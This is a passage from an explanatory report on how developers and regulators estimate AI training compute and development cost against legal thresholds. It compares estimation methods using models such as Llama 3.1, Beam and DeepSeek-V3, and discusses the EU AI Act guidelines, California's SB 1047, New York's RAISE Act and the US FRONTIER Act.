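Beam and Llama 3.1 405B, the largest Llama 3 model, have enough published data to try both methods on pre-training. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that Llama was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, and Meta lists the chip-hours in the model card, a short public summary of the model.

| | Beam | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 23.4 billion | 405 billion |
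| Training tokens | 23.8 trillion | 15.6 trillion |
| **Architecture-based estimate** | **3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP** | **3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP** |
| Chip-hours | 3.2 million (GB300) | 30.8 million (H100) |
| Peak speed per chip | 2,250 trillion FLOP/s | 989 trillion FLOP/s |
| Utilisation | 18%, during 77% of the time | About 40% |
| **Hardware-based estimate** | **3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP** | **4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP** |

Beam's hardware-based estimate starts with the 6,144 chips that Reflection used for 21.9 days, which at peak speed would come to 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Average utilisation was 18%, which lowers the figure to 4.7 × 10²⁴, still 41% above the architecture-based estimate. Most of that gap arises because only 77% of the 21.9 days went into training steps that contributed to the final model. The rest included hardware failures, restarts, work lost when the run went back to an earlier saved copy, and 1.7 days when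 the company used the cluster for other purposes. Allowing for this lowers the estimate to 3.6 × 10²⁴, about 8% above the architecture-based one. Rounding and slightly different averaging periods could explain the remaining difference.

L and U have to cover the same period. The Beam report also gives a utilisation of 21% for steady running, which excludes the slow periods after restarts. Applying 21% to the full 21.9 days, which include those periods, would give 5.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 64% above the architecture-based estimate.

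The same mistake could bring a model's estimated compute close to a legal threshold. *Apertus* (2025), the report on an open Swiss model with 70 billion parameters, says training took 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP and about 6 million chip-hours, not counting failures and downtime. The developers estimate that such a run would take 90 days on 4,096 chips, or 8.8 million chip-hours, with overheads included. Multiplying this longer time by the average speed during productive hours would give 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the EU threshold.

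For Llama, the hardware-based estimate is about 16% higher than the architecture-based one, partly because the simple formula leaves out attention on long texts. The chip-hours may also include interruptions. Meta's paper gives utilisation of 38% to 43% for different stages of pre-training, which alone varies the hardware-based estimate from 4.2 × 10²⁵ to 4.7 × 10²⁵. All these estimates are well above the EU threshold, so the choice of method makes no legal difference for Llama.

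An estimate based on pre-training alone can't establish whether Beam's cumulative training compute exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP. Beam's main reinforcement learning run used about 10,500 chips for about four weeks, more than twice the chip-hours of pre-training, but the Beam report's table of utilisation covers only pre-training. If the chips in the reinforcement learning run averaged more than about 12% of their BF16 peak, the total would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP. Reflection measured median utilisation of 13.7% and 7.7% in two earlier phases. Between 80% and 84% of the chips in the main run were generating answers, which usually achieves low utilisation, so the total may well be under the threshold.

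### Which method to prefer

Before training, the architecture-based method is easier because the developer has already chosen the size of the model and the amount of data. A hardware-based forecast also requires predicting how well the chips will run. Erben and colleagues consider malfunctions a minor problem, citing an estimate that failures every three hours reduced utilisation by only about 1% in Llama's training. Malfunctions were more disruptive in Beam's pre-training run, which needed 103 recoveries that each typically took about an hour to bring the cluster back near full speed. Late in the run, a set of fixes raised the productive share of the time from 73% to 92%, so a forecast that assumed 92% throughout would have substantially overestimated the productive time.

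The hardware-based method works better when training involves unusual techniques. For example, it includes the compute used for the practice games of a program like AlphaGo Zero without a separate formula, provided the games ran on the developer's own chips. But it does not distinguish operations by purpose, so the developer needs other records to subtract work that the Commission excludes, such as training the auxiliary models that score answers in reinforcement learning.

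Programs that run on the same chip at the same time are even harder to separate. A developer could run the excluded work on separate chips, though Erben and colleagues warn that the extra communication may slow training. The architecture-based method avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on which chips did the work.

Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware-based method for regulation because it is simple, works with any training technique and protects trade secrets. Developers may regard a model's design and dataset size as sensitive, but chip-hours usually reveal less, and a cloud company can help confirm them. The recommendation applies only if the regulator asks for totals by training phase. If a rule treats some techniques differently, they think only the architecture-based method is detailed enough.

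The Frontier Model Forum's *Measuring Training Compute* calls the architecture-based method "more precise and often preferable", and suggests the hardware-based one for a first assessment. Its disagreement with Erben and colleagues is smaller than it looks, because the Forum describes a cruder version of the hardware-based method, which multiplies chip-days by peak speed, with no mention of utilisation. For Llama, that would give 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, nearly three times the architecture-based estimate. The Forum also represents developers, who already know their models' designs, while Erben and colleagues were advising a regulator that may not know them.

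The case for the hardware-based method has a weakness, however, which is that MFU already depends on the architecture-based formula. A developer calculates it from tokens per second and the operations needed per token, and Reflection used 6 × P for the second of these. Putting that definition into the hardware-based formula gives:

C = N × L × H × (6 × P × tokens per second) ÷ (N × H) = 6 × P × D

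Because the number of chips and their peak speed cancel out, the close match between the two estimates for Beam is a check on the records of time and data but provides little evidence about whether 6 is the right factor. A regulator that receives chip-hours and an MFU cannot check the MFU without the model details that the method was meant to keep private. Counters built into the chips could provide a more independent figure, but the developer would have to subtract any recomputation from it.

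Epoch AI had utilisation estimates for only 22 models when it analysed the growth of training compute. Without a measured figure, an outsider has to guess, and the guess can be far off. In one of the Commission's examples, a language model with 1 billion parameters used 370,000 H100-hours. The Commission assumed 50% utilisation and got 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. For 6 × P × D to give the same result, the model would have needed about 108 trillion training tokens, three times as many as any other language model on the Commission's list. Either the chips ran far below 50% utilisation, or the hours included work that the formula doesn't count.

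A developer with both sets of records can catch such errors by doing both calculations. Erben and colleagues suggest calculating 6 × P × D for each phase and comparing it with the hardware-based estimate. If the two differ widely, the developer should do a more detailed calculation that accounts for the model's design, the length of the texts and the training procedure.

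## How is compute estimated when others did the work?

Both methods of estimating a training run's compute depend on records from whoever ran the chips. A developer that buys text generated by a closed model, hires a contractor or builds on another company's model often lacks those records. It usually has to estimate the compute from an invoice, a contract or a published description of the model.

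### Does bought data count?

A developer can send millions of prompts to a commercial model and train its own model on the answers. Unless those answers are publicly accessible, the European Commission counts the compute used to generate them toward the 10²⁵ threshold, but not toward the 10²³ threshold. Answers the developer rejected count too, because it needed them to find the best ones.

Developers could exploit two exemptions. The Commission excludes the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, because such data may be indistinguishable from other public text. It sets no condition about who published the data or when, so a developer could apparently generate a dataset, publish it and drop the compute from its total. Publishing would also give the data to competitors, which makes this less attractive. The Commission also excludes failed experiments in data generation.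 If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on only ten, the compute for the other 90 still counts, but none of it counts if the developer discards the whole batch.

Erben and colleagues would leave out the compute used to generate reusable synthetic data because such data keep their value after any one training run, so generating them resembles compiling a dataset more than training a model. Nobody counts the effort behind human-written text, and an auditor can't easily tell whether a dataset contains machine-written text or which model wrote it. One developer may also keep the best of 10 answers and another the best of 100, so producing the same sentence can take very different amounts of compute. UltraFeedback, a collection of AI-rated answers, drew on 17 models, and the compute behind many of them is secret. However, Erben and colleagues acknowledge that the AI Act's preamble supports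 counting this compute.

Casper and colleagues would count purchases, outsourced work and queries to outside models, because a narrow definition encourages developers to move work outside it. A developer can also shift between machine-written data, which are cheap but take a lot of compute, and human-written data, which are expensive but take none, to suit the rule. Casper and colleagues would exempt open resources, because anyone can use them and their records are often poor. But they suggest that regulators still count anything the developer itself released shortly before the project began, for example within six months. That would close the publication loophole in the Commission's rule.

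Casper and colleagues have the stronger argument when a developer orders data from a paid service. The objection about rejected drafts mostly doesn't apply, because a developer that does its own filtering pays for every token, including those it discards. The objection still applies when a developer buys a finished dataset from a vendor. If the vendor sells the same dataset to twenty customers, the Commission's guidelines also don't specify whether each customer must count all the compute or only a share.

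### From tokens to operations

Generating synthetic data can account for a sizeable part of the total compute. Epoch AI estimates that generating the data for phi-4, a small Microsoft model from 2024, took about 25% as much compute as pre-training it. The data came from a stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-4o. Epoch AI calls phi-4 a relatively extreme case, known for its large share of synthetic data. The example is also old, and developers now use models for more than writing text. The Chinese model Kimi K2, for example, learned partly in practice environments for which other models had written the tools, tasks and grading criteria.

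A developer can estimate the compute used to generate text it bought by multiplying the number of tokens by twice the number of active parameters in the seller's model. The hard part is guessing the number of parameters. Suppose a developer used 8.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for its own training run and bought 2 trillion tokens from a closed model. The developer concludes from the closed model's speed, price and performance that it has between 50 billion and 500 billion active parameters.

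- At 50 billion, the bought data took 2 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × (2 × 10¹²) = 2 × 10²³ FLOP.
- At 500 billion, they took ten times as much, or 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The total is therefore between 8.7 × 10²⁴ and 1.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer's model crosses the EU threshold only if the seller's model has more than 375 billion active parameters. The uncertainty about the seller's model is tenfold, but the total varies by only about 9% either side of the middle of its range, because the developer knows its own much larger share of the compute. That is well within the Commission's 30% margin, but the developer's model could still fall on either side of the threshold.

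Rejected text widens the range if the developer bought a finished dataset. The table compares a vendor that delivered everything it generated with one that generated 4 trillion tokens and discarded half.

| Active parameters of the seller's model | Total if the vendor kept everything | Total if the vendor discarded half |
|---|---|---|
| 50 billion | 8.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 8.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 200 billion | 9.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.01 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
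| 500 billion | 1.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 1.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

The seller's model processed more tokens than the dataset contains. It also had to process the prompts, at about 2 operations per active parameter for each token. A reasoning model may generate a long hidden chain of thought before each answer, which also requires forward passes. The developer should therefore start from the tokens on its bill rather than those in its training set, and check whether the bill includes hidden tokens.

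The European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope* (2025) would have allowed developers to use "reasonable estimates" for synthetic data when precise information was impractical to obtain, provided that they documented their method. The proposal accounted for the fact that a buyer may not know how much text the seller rejected. The final guidelines replaced it with the 30% margin on total compute.

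### Using the price as a cap

Casper and colleagues don't set out how to turn a price into an amount of compute. The simplest calculation gives an upper limit. A seller that isn't losing money can't spend more on chips than it charges. With round prices for illustration:

1. A chip-hour costs $2. At 30% of a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, a chip performs about 1.1 × 10¹⁸ operations in an hour.
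2. The seller charges $2 for a million tokens, which pays for one chip-hour.
3. The seller can therefore spend at most about 1.1 × 10¹² FLOP on each token. That corresponds to a model with about 540 billion active parameters.

For the 2 trillion tokens in the example, the cap is about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the total could be as high as 1.07 × 10²⁵ and the developer still can't rule out that its model crossed the threshold. If it had paid $1 per million tokens, the cap would be half as high and the total at most 9.6 × 10²⁴. The developer would then know its model was below the threshold without knowing anything about the seller's model.

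The calculation also works from the bill alone. At these prices, each dollar buys at most 5.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The developer's own run was 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP short of the threshold, so the model would have stayed under it with any bill below about $2.8 million. This calculation already includes prompts, hidden reasoning and rejected drafts, because the seller has to recover the cost of all of them.

Several assumptions could break the cap:

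- **The seller may be losing money.** AI companies sometimes sell below cost to win customers, and a buyer may have free credits or a discount from a wider deal.
- **The seller's chips may cost less than the market price.** A company that owns its chips may pay less than $2 an hour for them. For capacity that would otherwise stand idle, it may charge little more than the cost of electricity.
- **The chips may be faster.** Sellers can run a finished model in an 8-bit format, which doubles the H100's peak speed, and newer chips are faster still.
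- **Utilisation may exceed 30%.** That is unlikely when a chip generates long answers, but reading long prompts is more efficient.

If the chips cost $1 an hour and run in an 8-bit format at the same utilisation, the cap is four times as high. The developer's total could then be as much as 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the developer learns almost nothing from the cap. The true figure is probably much lower in most cases, because the price also has to cover staff, idle time, the cost of training the seller's model and any profit, so a developer shouldn't report the cap as its best estimate.

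The price is most useful for showing that small purchases fall well below the EU threshold. Even with the fourfold allowance, $100,000 buys at most about 2 × 10²³ FLOP, or 2% of that threshold.

### Work done by contractors

The European Commission regards a company as the provider of a model if it has the model developed on its behalf and puts it on the market under its own name, so that company is responsible for estimating the compute even when a contractor did the training. For a model built by a consortium, the provider is usually the coordinator. The Commission also treats later training on the provider's behalf as part of the same model's lifecycle, so a contractor's fine-tuning adds to the provider's cumulative compute.

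Contracted work should be the easiest kind of outside work to estimate, because the customer can demand records before signing. If the customer doesn't have a full log, it can still estimate compute from an invoice that lists chip-hours. Suppose a contractor bills for 50,000 H100-hours of fine-tuning. At the usual utilisation of 20% to 60%, the work took between 3.6 × 10²² and 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP. That is at most about 1% of the EU threshold, so the customer has little reason to seek a more exact figure unless its total is very close to the threshold.

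The compute behind contractors' data can be harder to estimate than training compute. Human-written answers take negligible compute, but a contractor might use a model to write answers and sell them as human work. The customer then has no token count and may not know there is any compute to estimate.

Some developers also offer fine-tuning as a service. The customer supplies the examples, the model's owner does the training, and the customer never receives the weights. The Commission decides case by case which of them has modified the model, and says that control over the weights may be an important factor. Judged by that factor, the modifier would often be the owner, which also has the records.

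### Models that someone else trained

A developer that starts from existing weights has to count the compute that produced them. If the original developer has published the number of active parameters and training tokens, anyone can estimate that compute by multiplying the two numbers together and then by 6. The estimate may leave out later training phases and private synthetic data, which developers describe less often.

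Rules differ most when a developer combines several models. In an example from Erben and colleagues, a developer joins ten models, each trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, into one mixture-of-experts model. The Commission's approach adds these up to 10²⁶ FLOP, before any further training. Erben and colleagues would use the largest single figure, 10²⁵ FLOP, because joining models doesn't necessarily create new abilities, although they admit that a developer could hide compute this way. For models merged by averaging their weights, they would add up the compute but count any shared base model only once. If all ten models in the example were freely available, Casper and colleagues wouldn't count their training compute.

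### The one-third rule

The European Commission treats a company that modifies another developer's model as the provider of a new model, with a provider's duties, only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. Its *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances".

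The April 2025 draft set fixed limits at a third of each threshold. The final version uses a proportion because the same amount of new data takes more compute on a larger model. If the modifier trains all the parameters in the ordinary way, the compute for the original training and for the modification is each 6 × P × D, with the same P. P therefore cancels out, and the modifier only has to compare the numbers of tokens. For Llama 3.1 405B, with 15.6 trillion training tokens, the limit would be 5.2 trillion.

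The final version also seems to have opened a gap. Suppose a company takes a model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and adds 2 × 10²⁴. The total of 1.1 × 10²⁵ is above the threshold for systemic risk, but the original developer stayed below that threshold, and the modifier used only 22% of the original compute, which is below the one-third limit. The draft required a modifier to add the two figures together if it knew the original compute or could reasonably be expected to know it. The European Commission explained in the draft that otherwise nobody would have assessed the systemic risk. The final guidelines dropped that rule, but the one-third limit is only indicative, so the Commission could still decide that such a modification had changed the risk enough to make the company a provider.

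### A default for missing data

A company that modifies a closed model may often be unable to find out or estimate how much compute was used to train the original. The European Commission says the documentation that providers prepare for the authorities covers computational resources, but the Commission's summary of what providers must give companies that build on their models doesn't mention compute.

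Section 3.2 of the guidelines then replaces the missing figure with a threshold. If the original model has systemic risk, the limit for the modification is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. For any other general-purpose model, it is a third of 10²³ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²².

This is a good default for missing data because it takes no guesswork and normally errs on the strict side, since it assumes that the original model only just reached its category. Suppose a company uses 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to modify a model with systemic risk that took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. The modification used 12% of the original training compute, so the company isn't a provider if it knows the original figure. If it doesn't know that figure, it exceeds the default limit and becomes a provider. A modifier therefore has a good reason to ask for the real number or make a serious attempt to estimate it.

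The default for ordinary models may be too strict, since their training compute ranges from about 10²³ to 10²⁵ FLOP. If the original model was trained with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the true limit is 80 times the default. The modifier is then held to the stricter limit even though the original developer is keeping the figure secret. The default can also be too lenient for models with systemic risk, because the Commission can designate a model that used less than 10²⁵ FLOP, and a third of that model's actual compute would be lower than the default limit.

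The default only helps decide whether the modifier is a provider. A modifier that is a provider still needs an estimate of the original model's compute to calculate the new model's cumulative total, and the guidelines give no figure to use instead.

They offer none for bought data either, although a similar default would work there. A regulator could tell developers to count 10¹² FLOP for every token they buy from a closed model, unless they have evidence for a different figure. This is equivalent to assuming that the model has 500 billion active parameters. The developer in the earlier example would then be at 1.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just over the threshold, and would have a reason to ask the seller for a better number. The regulator would have to revise the default as models change, and sellers with larger models would have no reason to correct the underestimate.

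## How is the cost of development estimated?

A company's accounts record what it paid and when, but a cost threshold often concerns a single model. A developer that owns its chips, for example, receives no bill for a training run. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimate that the hardware used to train OpenAI's GPT-4 cost $800 million to acquire, while the value it lost during the final training run, plus the electricity, came to $40 million.

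Developers that rent chips get a bill, but large customers negotiate discounts. Cottier and colleagues asked cloud companies for quotes and found that actual prices could be substantially lower than published ones. A developer knows its own discount, but a regulator usually doesn't, and two developers may pay very different amounts for identical runs.

If the developer and the cloud company belong to the same group, they can set almost any price between themselves, and there may be no outside price to compare it with. Google, for example, trains its models on TPUs, chips it designs itself. At the time of Cottier and colleagues' study, Google had rented out TPUs but never sold them. Cottier and colleagues estimated that a TPU v4 cost about $2,200 to make and that a comparable chip from another company would have sold for about $12,100. They used a figure in between, about $5,200.

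The cost of research that benefits several models is even harder to assign. Suppose a company spends $50 million on experiments and uses the results in two models, whose final training runs cost $70 million and $30 million. If it splits the research cost evenly, the first model cost $95 million in total. If it divides the research cost in proportion to the training runs, that model cost $105 million. Casper and colleagues accept that some ambiguity of this kind is inevitable.

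People also disagree about which kinds of spending to count. Casper and colleagues exclude human labour, operations and hardware purchases from their definition of development. Cottier and colleagues found that research staff accounted for 29–49% of the full development cost of four models, including GPT-4, if shares granted to employees count as pay.

### Two ways to price a training run

The simpler measure is cloud-price cost, which values the run as if the developer had rented every chip:

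Cloud-price cost = chip-hours × market rental price per chip-hour

This method requires only one price, which outsiders can look up. For a developer that owns its chips, the result is hypothetical, much like a fair-value estimate of an asset that nobody has sold.

Amortised cost is closer to what an owner gives up. It charges the run for the value that the hardware loses while the run is using it, plus energy. Cottier and colleagues assume that hardware loses about 28% of its value each year, in line with the rate at which newer chips offer more computing for the same money. For runs of up to a few months, their formula is approximately:

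Amortised cost = value per chip at the start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32 + energy

There are 8,760 hours in a year. The factor is 0.32, slightly more than 28%, because a chip loses value fastest at the start, when it has the most to lose. Their figures for Nvidia's A100 show how the calculation works:

1. The chip alone cost about $15,000 in 2020. The rest of the server multiplies that by 1.66, and the network connecting the servers by another 1.23, for a total of about $30,600.
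2. If training starts a year after the purchase, the hardware is worth 72% of that, or about $22,200.
3. Each hour of training then uses up about 80 cents of its value.
4. Suppose the chip and its share of the server have a rated power of 0.8 kilowatts, and electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. The hardware draws about 75% of its rated power, and cooling and other overheads add 10–25%, so energy adds 5 or 6 cents.

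The total is about 86 cents per chip-hour. Chips made up an average of 44% of amortised cost in the study, so counting only their price would miss more than half of the cost.

The formula includes hardware costs only for the hours that the run used. If a cluster is idle a fifth of the time, its owner also has to recover the cost of the idle hours, which raises the hardware cost of each productive hour by a quarter. The method also leaves out data centre buildings, maintenance staff and interest on loans. A cloud company's rental price has to cover all of these and leave a profit, so an estimate based on cloud prices should normally be higher.

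Cottier and colleagues estimated training costs for 41 models that were among the ten largest by training compute when they came out, using a database of 142 hardware prices from 2015 to 2023. Estimates based on cloud prices were about twice as high on average as amortised estimates, but they grew at nearly the same rate, 2.5 times a year compared with 2.4 for the amortised estimates. The choice of measure therefore has little effect on estimates of growth, but it can change whether a model is judged to have crossed a fixed cost threshold.

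For two older models, they could compare both measures with figures based on the developers' own accounts:

| Model | Cloud-price cost | Amortised cost | Based on the developer's accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM-176B | $2.0 million | $0.8 million | About $1.2 million |
| OPT-175B | $1.5 million | $0.7 million | $2.0 million |

Cottier and colleagues estimated the cost of BLOOM's final training run as 37% of the project's grant of about €3 million, because the run used 37% of the project's energy. For OPT, they multiplied 793.5 hours of training by the cluster's cost of $2,500 an hour, as recorded in Meta's training log. The amortised measure was closer to the resulting figure for BLOOM, and the cloud-price measure was closer for OPT, so the two comparisons don't establish which measure is more accurate.

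Cottier and colleagues recommend the amortised measure for the largest models wherever it is feasible, because the developers of these models usually own their chips or have private deals. A regulator might still reasonably prefer the cloud-price measure, because the regulator can look up the price and needs only the chip-hours from the developer. The amortised measure requires a purchase price, a purchase date and a rate of depreciation, all of which the developer supplies or chooses.

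No newer comparison of this size appears to exist. Recent papers usually report chip-hours and, if they give a cost, assume a rental price of about $2 per chip-hour. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists 2.1 million H100-hours for OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss but no cost. For reinforcement learning on MiniMax-M1, a Chinese model, it lists about 258,000 chip-hours and $530,000, or roughly $2.05 per chip-hour.

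*Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (2026), a paper on a small biology project, also assumes $2.00, close to the median on-demand price of its chip in 2026. More than half of the project's $7,703 budget depends on that assumption. Most of the rest is the list price of the tokens used by the AI agents that helped with the research. A large developer using its own models for such work would have no bill for the tokens either, and would have to estimate their cost from the chips the models ran on.

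### When the price decides the result

The assumed price of computing time can greatly affect the estimated cost. Pre-training Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million H100-hours, which would cost about $62 million at $2 an hour and $108 million at $3.50. If the threshold is $100 million, the model crosses it at about $3.25 an hour. For the same training run, a developer could arrive at the lower price by using the rate for a three-year commitment, or the higher one by using the on-demand rate.

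Switching to the other measure could have the same effect. In Cottier and colleagues' study, amortised cost was on average half the cloud-price cost. If that ratio held for Llama, its estimated cost would fall from $108 million to about $54 million.

The example covers only cost, because Llama's compute of roughly 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP was below the 10²⁶ threshold in American laws. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP on H100s would take about 70 million chip-hours at 40% of their 16-bit peak speed. At $2 an hour, that run would cost $140 million, and the hourly price would have to fall below about $1.42 for the total to be under $100 million. Training in an 8-bit format at the same utilisation would take half the hours and cost $70 million at $2 an hour. A rule that requires both 10²⁶ FLOP and $100 million could therefore exempt a developer because it used its chips more efficiently.

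### What DeepSeek's $6 million left out

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the cost of training the Chinese model at $5.576 million. DeepSeek got this figure by multiplying the 2.788 million hours it used on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, by an assumed rental price of $2 per hour. The training ran on what the report calls "our cluster", so an estimate based on rental prices doesn't show what DeepSeek actually spent. In early 2025, many people took the figure as a sign that advanced AI had become cheap.

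*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses the same model's design to estimate that it cost $2.9 million. Its estimate of 2.5 million chip-hours is close to DeepSeek's. Most of the difference between the two cost estimates comes from the price per chip-hour, which works out at about $1.16 in the paper. At $3.50 per chip-hour, DeepSeek's chip-hours would have cost $9.8 million.

The narrow scope probably matters more. DeepSeek's reported cost covers pre-training, an extension to longer texts and post-training, and the report says it excludes earlier research and small-scale experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the total compute used to develop a model is usually 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run, with a median of 2.2. That range would put the cost of DeepSeek-V3's development compute at about $7 million to $22 million.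 This estimate is rough because the range is based on a few older projects such as BLOOM, where smaller versions of the model took about 63% of the compute.

Casper and colleagues point out that the $6 million also excludes the cost of training R1, a more powerful DeepSeek model whose output the company used as part of V3's training data. The figure leaves out wages and the purchase of the cluster too.

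DeepSeek's figure is still a reasonable estimate of what the final training would have cost someone renting chips at $2 an hour. It would be a poor answer under a law that required developers to report the whole cost of development, so the law would have to define which of the two costs it covers.

### California's hypothetical price

California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, originally had a compute threshold but no cost test. An amendment added a cost test, so a model had to exceed both 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to be covered. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, considered this a severe weakening of the bill. According to the legal blog Inside Global Tech, the cost test was meant to exclude models from small companies.

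The final text, reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), valued the compute at the "average market prices of cloud compute at the start of training", which the developer was to assess reasonably. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes the test in nearly the same words.

This solved most of the accounting problems. Because the law used a market price instead of the actual one, it made no difference whether the developer owned its chips, had a discount or rented from an affiliate. Shared research was not an issue either, since the test covered only the cost of the compute used to train the model. The law also fixed the price at the start of training, so later changes in the market couldn't alter the result.

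The developer still had to forecast the number of chip-hours before the run and decide what "average" price meant, since the definition didn't specify which cloud companies to include or whether to use on-demand or long-term rates. A developer in Meta's position could have defended either $2 or $3.50. An official price for each type of chip, updated every month or so, would have removed most of that freedom.

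A second test applied to developers that fine-tuned a covered model. It required at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and a cost of more than $10 million. On H100s at 40% utilisation, that much compute takes about 21 million chip-hours, so the cost would stay below $10 million only if a chip-hour cost less than about 48 cents. The exact price therefore hardly mattered, because almost any fine-tuning run that met the compute threshold would also exceed the cost threshold.

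SB 1047 also raised its dollar amounts with inflation from 2026, and the state agency that could adjust the compute threshold had no power to change the $100 million cost threshold. But computing tends to get cheaper. If rental prices followed the trend that Cottier and colleagues use for depreciation, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP that cost $140 million would cost about $101 million a year later and $73 million the year after. The cost test would have exempted more and more models that passed the compute threshold.

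### New York's short-lived cost test

New York's RAISE Act originally used similar tests. As the law firm Alston & Bird explains, the version Governor Hochul signed in December 2025 defined a frontier model as one that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million in compute to train. It also covered models distilled from these if the distillation cost more than $5 million. A "large developer" had to have trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute for such models.

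The last condition, on total cost, could matter only for companies whose frontier models were all distilled, because any developer that had trained an ordinary frontier model had already spent $100 million. Such a company would have had to estimate and add up the costs of several small projects, including the cost of getting training data from the larger model.

Mowshowitz's *RTFB*, a commentary on the bill, reports that "compute cost" meant the published market price of cloud compute, as reasonably assessed by whoever did the training. He called this "as clear and generous as one could hope". It was clearer than California's wording in that a published price excludes private discounts. But cloud companies publish several prices for the same chip, and the developer could still choose among them.

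The cost test was in force for about a week at most. Alston & Bird gave 19 March 2026 as the date the original text would take effect, and Pozza, Scott and White report in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) that Hochul signed the final amendment on 27 March. Lawmakers had already agreed to replace the test when she signed the original Act, according to the National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026).

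Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that, for the heavier duties, the amendment switched to the $500 million revenue test in California's SB 53, which also counts affiliates' revenue. An earlier version of SB 53 set the threshold at $100 million to avoid overburdening smaller startups, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly.

Revenue requires much less estimation because companies already calculate it, often with an auditor, and don't have to divide it among models. The main uncertainty is which companies count as affiliates. But revenue measures the size of a business, not its spending on AI. A laboratory with billions from investors and few customers would avoid the heavier duties that would apply to a large retailer that trained one frontier model. Both would still need a compute estimate to determine whether they had a frontier model.

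### Company-wide spending in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act also measures spending, but for the whole company, including affiliates. Its lower threshold is $1 billion in "AI-related development expenditures" and more than $50 million in revenue, and its higher threshold is $10 billion in expenditures and more than $5 billion in revenue, all over 36 months. Because the lower threshold requires little revenue, a well-funded laboratory with modest sales could meet it. In their announcement, released by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, the sponsors describe the link to "substantial AI research and development investments" as a way to spare smaller innovators.

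The US House of Representatives referred the bill to two committees on 23 July 2026. Kelley reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026) that a cosponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, was pushing for a committee session on it in September. Saxena reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) that no AI bill that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September.

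The US House of Representatives defines the expenditures in the bill as amounts "paid or incurred" that are attributable to developing, training, fine-tuning, modifying, securing or evaluating AI. A company doesn't need to assume a rental price or divide research between two models, because both models count toward the same total. A low figure for a single training run, like DeepSeek's, wouldn't establish that total.

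The main problem is then deciding how much of the spending to attribute to development. Developers use the same chips to train models and to serve customers, and only training is clearly development. Suppose a company spends $1.5 billion on chips and has no other relevant costs. If it attributes 60% of that spending to development, its total is $900 million. At 70%, the total is $1.05 billion, and the company becomes a large frontier developer. To support either figure, it would need records of how it used the chips and, for recent purchases, a forecast of how it will use them. The same problem arises with the wages of engineers who work on both research and products. The definition also has no specific rule for pay in shares.

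The bill disregards whether a company records spending as an immediate expense or spreads it over several years. Read literally, that means the full price of chips counts when the company buys them, rather than gradually as they lose value. For hardware like GPT-4's, the total would include $800 million rather than $40 million. After 36 months, the purchase would drop out of the total even if the company was still training on the same chips. A developer that rented its chips would add to its total every month, so two companies with identical training programmes could cross the threshold at different times.

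Including affiliates stops a group from hiding spending in a subsidiary, but it could mean counting the same money twice. If one affiliate buys chips for $600 million and charges a second affiliate $500 million to use them, the group has spent $600 million on outside suppliers, but the two affiliates' separate accounts add up to $1.1 billion. Ordinary consolidated accounts cancel out payments within a group, but the definition does not require this.

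Spending on security and evaluation also counts under the FRONTIER bill. Casper and colleagues would exempt work that only reduces risks to society, so that a threshold doesn't discourage it. Developers would then have to estimate how much they spent on that work, separately from safety work that also makes the model more capable. Counting all of this spending avoids the need for those estimates, but it means that safety spending can push a company toward the threshold.

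## How far off are the estimates in practice?

Researchers usually check an estimate of training compute against another estimate, because nobody counts the operations directly and there is no exact figure to compare it with. Compute estimates for the same finished run should agree, since the run took a definite number of operations, but cost estimates can differ because they assume different prices.

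### Comparing the two methods

The main comparison, in Erben and colleagues' *Training Compute Thresholds*, covers 23 models from Epoch AI's database whose developers had disclosed enough for both a hardware-based and an architecture-based estimate. On average, the higher estimate was about 1.4 times the lower one, with a standard deviation of 0.68. In a regression, one set of estimates accounted for about 90% of the variation in the other (R² = 0.897).

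Some gaps were much larger than the average. The ratio of the higher estimate to the lower one can't be less than 1, so an average of 1.4 with a standard deviation of 0.68 means that the two estimates must have differed by a factor of about 2.4 or more for at least one model.

The R² overstates how closely the estimates agree. Training compute varies so much between models that R² would be high even if the two estimates for each model differed by a factor of two. R² would also stay the same if one method always gave three times the right answer.

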